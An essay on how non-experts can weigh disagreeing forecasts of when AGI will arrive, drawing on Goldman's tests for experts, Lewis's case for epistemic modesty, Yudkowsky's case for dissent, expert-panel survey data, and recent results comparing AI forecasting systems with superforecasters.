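### Who the experts are

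None of the experts has all the relevant knowledge. AI researchers understand how the systems work, and staff at the leading companies see new models before anyone else. Economists study how much extra researchers and money speed up innovation. Philosophers have examined the arguments that AI faces a barrier in principle. Superforecasters have the best measured forecasting record, though mostly on short-range geopolitical questions.

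In *AI Timelines* (2021), Karnofsky argued that no field specialised in forecasting AI timelines and that no job or credential made someone an expert on them. The reports he relied on drew on AI, neuroscience, economic history and probability theory. He objected to relying on AI researchers alone, which he compared to asking solar or oil companies to forecast climate change. AI researchers know part of the answer, but building a technology differs from forecasting it. He also doubted that the question suited an academic field, because it is more like predicting an election than studying how governments work.

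This is less true in 2026. METR and Epoch AI measure AI progress full time, the AI Futures Project revises its forecasts every few months, and the Forecasting Research Institute has run its panel since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that the 339 experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first surveys, which partly answers Karnofsky's complaint that AI researchers didn't seem to be thinking very hard about the matter. But the field is far less established than climate science. It is small, it has no agreed method, and most of its AGI forecasts cannot yet be checked.

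Karnofsky imagined a sceptic who says "call me back when there's a mature field". He replied that there may not be time to wait, and that publishing a claim is the best way to attract people who can refute it. He added that if everyone ignored ideas without expert consensus, no new idea could gain acceptance. These are good reasons to examine short timelines now, but not to believe them, since false ideas also start without a consensus.

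### Goldman's five tests

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a layperson can choose between experts who disagree. He compares the layperson to a juror who didn't see the crime but can still find out whether a witness was there and has good eyesight. For experts, he suggests looking at their arguments, their track records, their interests and biases, how many other experts agree with them, and how others rate their expertise.

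Goldman defines an expert as someone who has a substantial body of true beliefs about a subject, many more than most people have, and can use them to answer new questions. Being slightly less wrong than everyone else isn't enough, so there may be no experts on the date of AGI, only what Goldman calls reputational experts, people widely believed to be experts. The Forecasting Research Institute chose its panel partly by reputation, looking for people policymakers would be inclined to consult.

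A layperson often can't judge an expert's arguments directly, but can check whether each side answers the other's objections. For example, someone who can't follow van Rooij and colleagues' theorem can still check whether they have answered Guerzhoy's objection that the theorem would also rule out image recognition. The risk is that the layperson will mistake skill in debate for expertise.

Agreement among experts counts for less if they got their opinions from each other. Suppose a forecaster who is right 80% of the time says AGI will arrive by 2050. She is four times as likely to say this if it is true as if it is false, which is a likelihood ratio of 4. If a second forecaster with the same record independently agrees, the combined ratio is 16. If he always repeats what she says, it stays at 4. If he repeats her half the time and otherwise judges for himself, he is 90% likely to agree if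 she is right and 60% likely if she is wrong, so the combined ratio is only 6.

Goldman concluded that a follower's agreement adds no evidence if the follower would have agreed whether or not the leader was right. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, rejects this as a general principle and argues that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. One reason to side with Coady is that people choose whom to follow, so if they are good at recognising reliable forecasters, the size of a forecaster's following is some evidence of reliability.

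Experts on timelines share many sources. Simon and Vasco, in *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky’s AI timelines*, found that six of the nine pieces in Karnofsky's summary came from Open Philanthropy, which he helped run, as he acknowledged. Open Philanthropy also helped fund the panel. A shared funder doesn't make evidence wrong, but shared data can spread a mistake to everyone who uses it. When the institute asked what share of American work hours AI would assist by 2030, it told respondents that the share had recently been 2%. A later version of the study behind that figure suggested about 4%, so the panel may have started from about half the true figure.

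The panel's computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave very similar forecasts. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent groups would be, because they follow much of the same news and many of the same benchmarks.

**Appraisals by others** include degrees, prizes and peer review. Simon and Vasco judged that credible experts had reviewed all but two of the Open Philanthropy reports behind Karnofsky's forecast. Those reviews support the methods more than the dates, because Karnofsky combined the reports himself and didn't say how much weight he gave each one. Most credentials in this debate are for something other than forecasting. A prize for inventing a learning algorithm is excellent evidence that the winner understands them, but weaker evidence about what AI will do in 2040.

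People most often mention the **interests** of AI company leaders, who find it easier to attract investors and staff if people expect AGI soon. If a chief executive would predict AGI within three years whatever they privately thought, the prediction would not be evidence. Other people have interests too. Fast progress would embarrass a critic who has built a reputation on AI's limits, and groups that study AI risk find it easier to raise money when the risk seems near. A forecast deserves more weight when it goes against the forecaster's interests, as it would if the head of an AI company told investors that AGI was decades away.

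The people with the clearest financial interest nonetheless have one of the better recent **track records**. In Todd's comparison of recent forecasts, company leaders expected progress only slightly too soon, while AI researchers and superforecasters expected it too late. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* notes that in 2022 researchers expected AI to write simple Python programs around 2027. A year later they said 2025, although AI could arguably do it already. But those forecasts could be checked within a year or two, so a false one would soon embarrass whoever made it. Nobody can check a claim about superintelligence until much later, and that is when interests have the most room to distort what people say.

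A good short-range record can also mislead. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, imagines a world with a 2% chance of a pandemic or other catastrophe each year. Until one happens, a forecaster who always says 0% will have a better record than one who correctly says 2%. The chance of a decade without one is about 82%, so ten years of scores would usually favour the wrong forecaster. Sempere also reports that his own group of successful forecasters, Samotsvety, expected more from AI than the forecasters in the institute's study of existential risk did. Forecasters picked for their records can therefore still disagree about AI.

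### The case for deferring

*In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) argues that people should give their own opinion no more weight than that of any equally qualified person, and should give true experts much more weight. Lewis imagines Adam and Beatrice, who are equally good judges and have shared all their evidence about whether a tree is an oak. Adam thinks the probability is 80%, and Beatrice thinks it is 40%. An outsider who knew nothing about trees would have no reason to favour either and would say 60%. Lewis concludes that Adam and Beatrice should also say 60%. If Adam moves back towards 80% because his reasons still seem good to him, he counts those reasons twice, since his original figure already includes them.

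Averaging more people's guesses reduces the error further. If the errors are independent and centred on the truth, the average of 100 guesses has about a tenth of the error of a typical guess. Lewis therefore recommends finding the group most likely to know the answer and believing what it agrees on, or having little confidence in any answer if the group is divided.

Experts may already know the arguments that many people think refute them. Lewis gives the example of a student who learns in an introductory course that a minimum wage must put some workers out of work. Economists know this argument, and many of them support a minimum wage anyway, so they probably know something the student doesn't. Showing that the experts are biased or have forecast badly isn't enough either. Lewis asks anyone who dismisses them, "How are you better?" A person with the same biases and no forecasting record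 has no advantage over them, and probably knows less.

This is hard to apply to AI mainly because someone has to choose the group. AI researchers, superforecasters and company leaders give different answers, so anyone who picks or weights these groups is already relying on their own judgement about AI and forecasting. Lewis's calculation also depends on the experts' errors being independent. If any two experts' errors have a correlation of 0.25, averaging 100 experts only halves the typical error. Finally, *Epistemic modesty* (2017) describes the simplest version of the problem as one in which the person who disagrees with you shares your prior, but people who disagree about AGI often have very different priors.

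Deference can also make a group learn more slowly. A commenter on Lewis's essay describes people who guess a cow's weight one after another and move their guesses towards the average so far. If each person guesses halfway between their own estimate and that average, 100 people do only about as well as 42 who guess independently. One way to avoid this is to report two figures. Adam can say that the tree looks to him 80% likely to be an oak, so that others can use his evidence, and still bet as if the probability were 60%.

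### The case for dissent

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of superintelligence, argued against this kind of modesty in his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*. He thinks the majority view deserves trust when somebody could gain by correcting it. Anyone who knows a share is too cheap can profit by buying it, so an amateur should rarely expect to beat the stock market. But nobody could make money in the same way by correcting the Bank of Japan, which Yudkowsky thought was creating too little money. He sided with the economists who criticised it, and believed the results of the bank's 2013 policy change proved them right.

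Forecasts of AGI are more like the central bank's decisions than like stock prices. People can bet on what AI will do next year, but someone who knew that AGI would arrive in 2070 would have to wait more than 40 years to collect, and someone who knew that it would never arrive couldn't collect at all. So if most experts are wrong about distant dates, we shouldn't expect anyone to have corrected them.

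But this argument equally supports people who think the experts' timelines are too short and people who think they are too long. Weak incentives explain how a mistake could survive, but don't show that there is one. As Lewis points out, most cranks also have a story about why the establishment ignores them. Yudkowsky's example is stronger than theirs because he could name the policy he thought was wrong, cite economists who agreed, and compare those economists' expectations with what happened.

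Lewis also suggests publishing as a way to test whether a dissenter has found something new. If experts see the evidence and change their minds, it was as good as the dissenter thought, but if they barely change their views, the dissenter should become less confident. This test takes time, and experts may ignore an outsider, but it works equally well for any kind of dissent.

### A spread of opinion

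Deferring to the panel means adopting a wide range of dates. In the panel's first three waves, 49% of the variation in experts' forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty, and 51% from disagreement between them. Suppose two experts have average dates of 2040 and 2060, each with a standard deviation of ten years. Their disagreement and their individual uncertainty each contribute a variance of 100, half the total. Even if we knew which of the two was the better forecaster and ignored the other, half the variation would remain.

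The institute calculated these percentages from questions about things like electricity use and mathematics tests, so they may not hold exactly for AGI. But the panel's later forecast of AGI is also very broad, with about a 20% chance by 2039 and 60% by 2065. A person who expects AGI in 2040 and one who expects it in 2065 can therefore both be close to expert opinion, as long as neither is very sure. Someone who is 95% confident in one of those decades disagrees with the experts, even if the date is close to their median.

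### Two dissenters

Two invented dissenters, Nora and Theo, disagree with the panel much more. Nora is 90% sure that AGI will never exist, and Theo is 90% sure that it will exist by the end of 2027. Both use the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI, which covers only systems that are on sale. If they start from the panel's view, as Lewis recommends, we can calculate how much new evidence each needs.

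| | Nora: never | Theo: by the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Panel's probability | At most 20%, its figure for "not this century" | Not asked; 2% assumed here |
| Likelihood ratio needed to reach 90% | At least 36 | About 440 |
| What they must describe | A barrier that permanently blocks every route to AGI | A mechanism that could produce AGI within 13 months |
| What they must explain | Why experts miss the barrier | Why experts underrate the mechanism |

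Evidence that the panel has already taken into account doesn't help either of them to reach these ratios.

Someone who claims that AI will never reach superintelligence needs more than a list of things AI does badly. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* points out that AI models can't learn from video nearly as well as language models learn from text, and argues that more computing power won't fix this. But it accepts that someone will solve the problem eventually, so it supports only the claim that scaling won't be enough, which many experts also believe. Someone who relies on Gödel's theorem instead needs to say what logicians have overlooked, because they know the argument and most reject it.

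She also has to explain why the panel gives an 80% chance of AGI this century. Superforecasters also say 80%, and the different kinds of expert mostly agree, so it isn't enough to say that AI researchers want to believe in their own work. Her explanation also has to cover people whose careers don't depend on AI.

Theo has a mechanism, AI that speeds up AI research, and some evidence that experts underrate it. In spring 2026, the median expert on the panel didn't expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks at 80% success until 2030. While the survey was still open, METR published a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. Even at the slow pace of one doubling every seven months, that horizon would reach eight hours around February 2027. The panel also couldn't have taken into account METR's assessment of Anthropic, which came out six months after the survey closed.

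This supports an earlier date than the panel's, but not one as early as Theo's. If experts overestimate the remaining wait by a factor of two, their median moves from 2050 to 2038. To move it to the end of 2027, they would have to overestimate the wait about 15-fold. Theo also has to explain how automated AI research would lead so quickly to AI that can do nearly every office job, the step Tadepalli doubts, and why no company or government would delay its release. Even Lifland and colleagues, whose timelines are among the shortest, give at most a 65% chance that AI will beat top experts by the end of 2027.

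If the claims were about superintelligence instead of AGI, Nora's would be easier to defend, because AI could match professionals and then stop improving. Theo's would be harder, because AI would have to go well beyond AGI by the same deadline.

### AI systems as forecasters

People who don't know which experts to trust can now also ask an AI system. For example, the company Cassi AI's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, gets forecasts from several models and has another model combine them.

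In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reported a similar result from the forecasting platform Metaculus, where ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, which could easily be chance. Professionals had won by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The best people still have a small edge as individuals, since four of the ten professionals ranked above every bot.

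Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the institute's comparison. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but some of its objections are sound. The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, when they worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, although they usually do better in teams. Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a forecast. One older model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it could see. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, found that none of the benchmark's 527 entrants, including the superforecasters' median forecast, had reliably beaten the prices they were given.

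Skill at forecasting ordinary questions may not carry over to AGI. AGI has never arrived before, so there is no base rate to calculate. Markets can't reliably predict its arrival either, because traders have little reason to tie up money for decades. AI systems also learn from what people have written, including the surveys and forecasts described above. If a system reads that the panel's median is 2050 and gives a similar date, its forecast is more like the opinion of Goldman's follower than an independent one.

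*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) calls AI progress an anomaly because forecasting methods that work well on other subjects seem to fail on it. In summer 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year, but OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September. AI systems therefore seem to share the human tendency to underestimate AI, and consulting more of them won't correct it.

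They have also been weaker at conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else does. Alexander reports that the institute found a large gap about a year ago, and that researchers expect it to close gradually. This matters for forecasting AGI because its arrival date depends on whether governments or companies slow development. The institute is now testing AI systems with *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what difference it makes. A good result would show that the systems can handle cause and effect in a game, but to find out whether they can forecast AI progress, someone would have to score them on many questions about it that resolve soon, such as how long METR's time horizon will be in a year.
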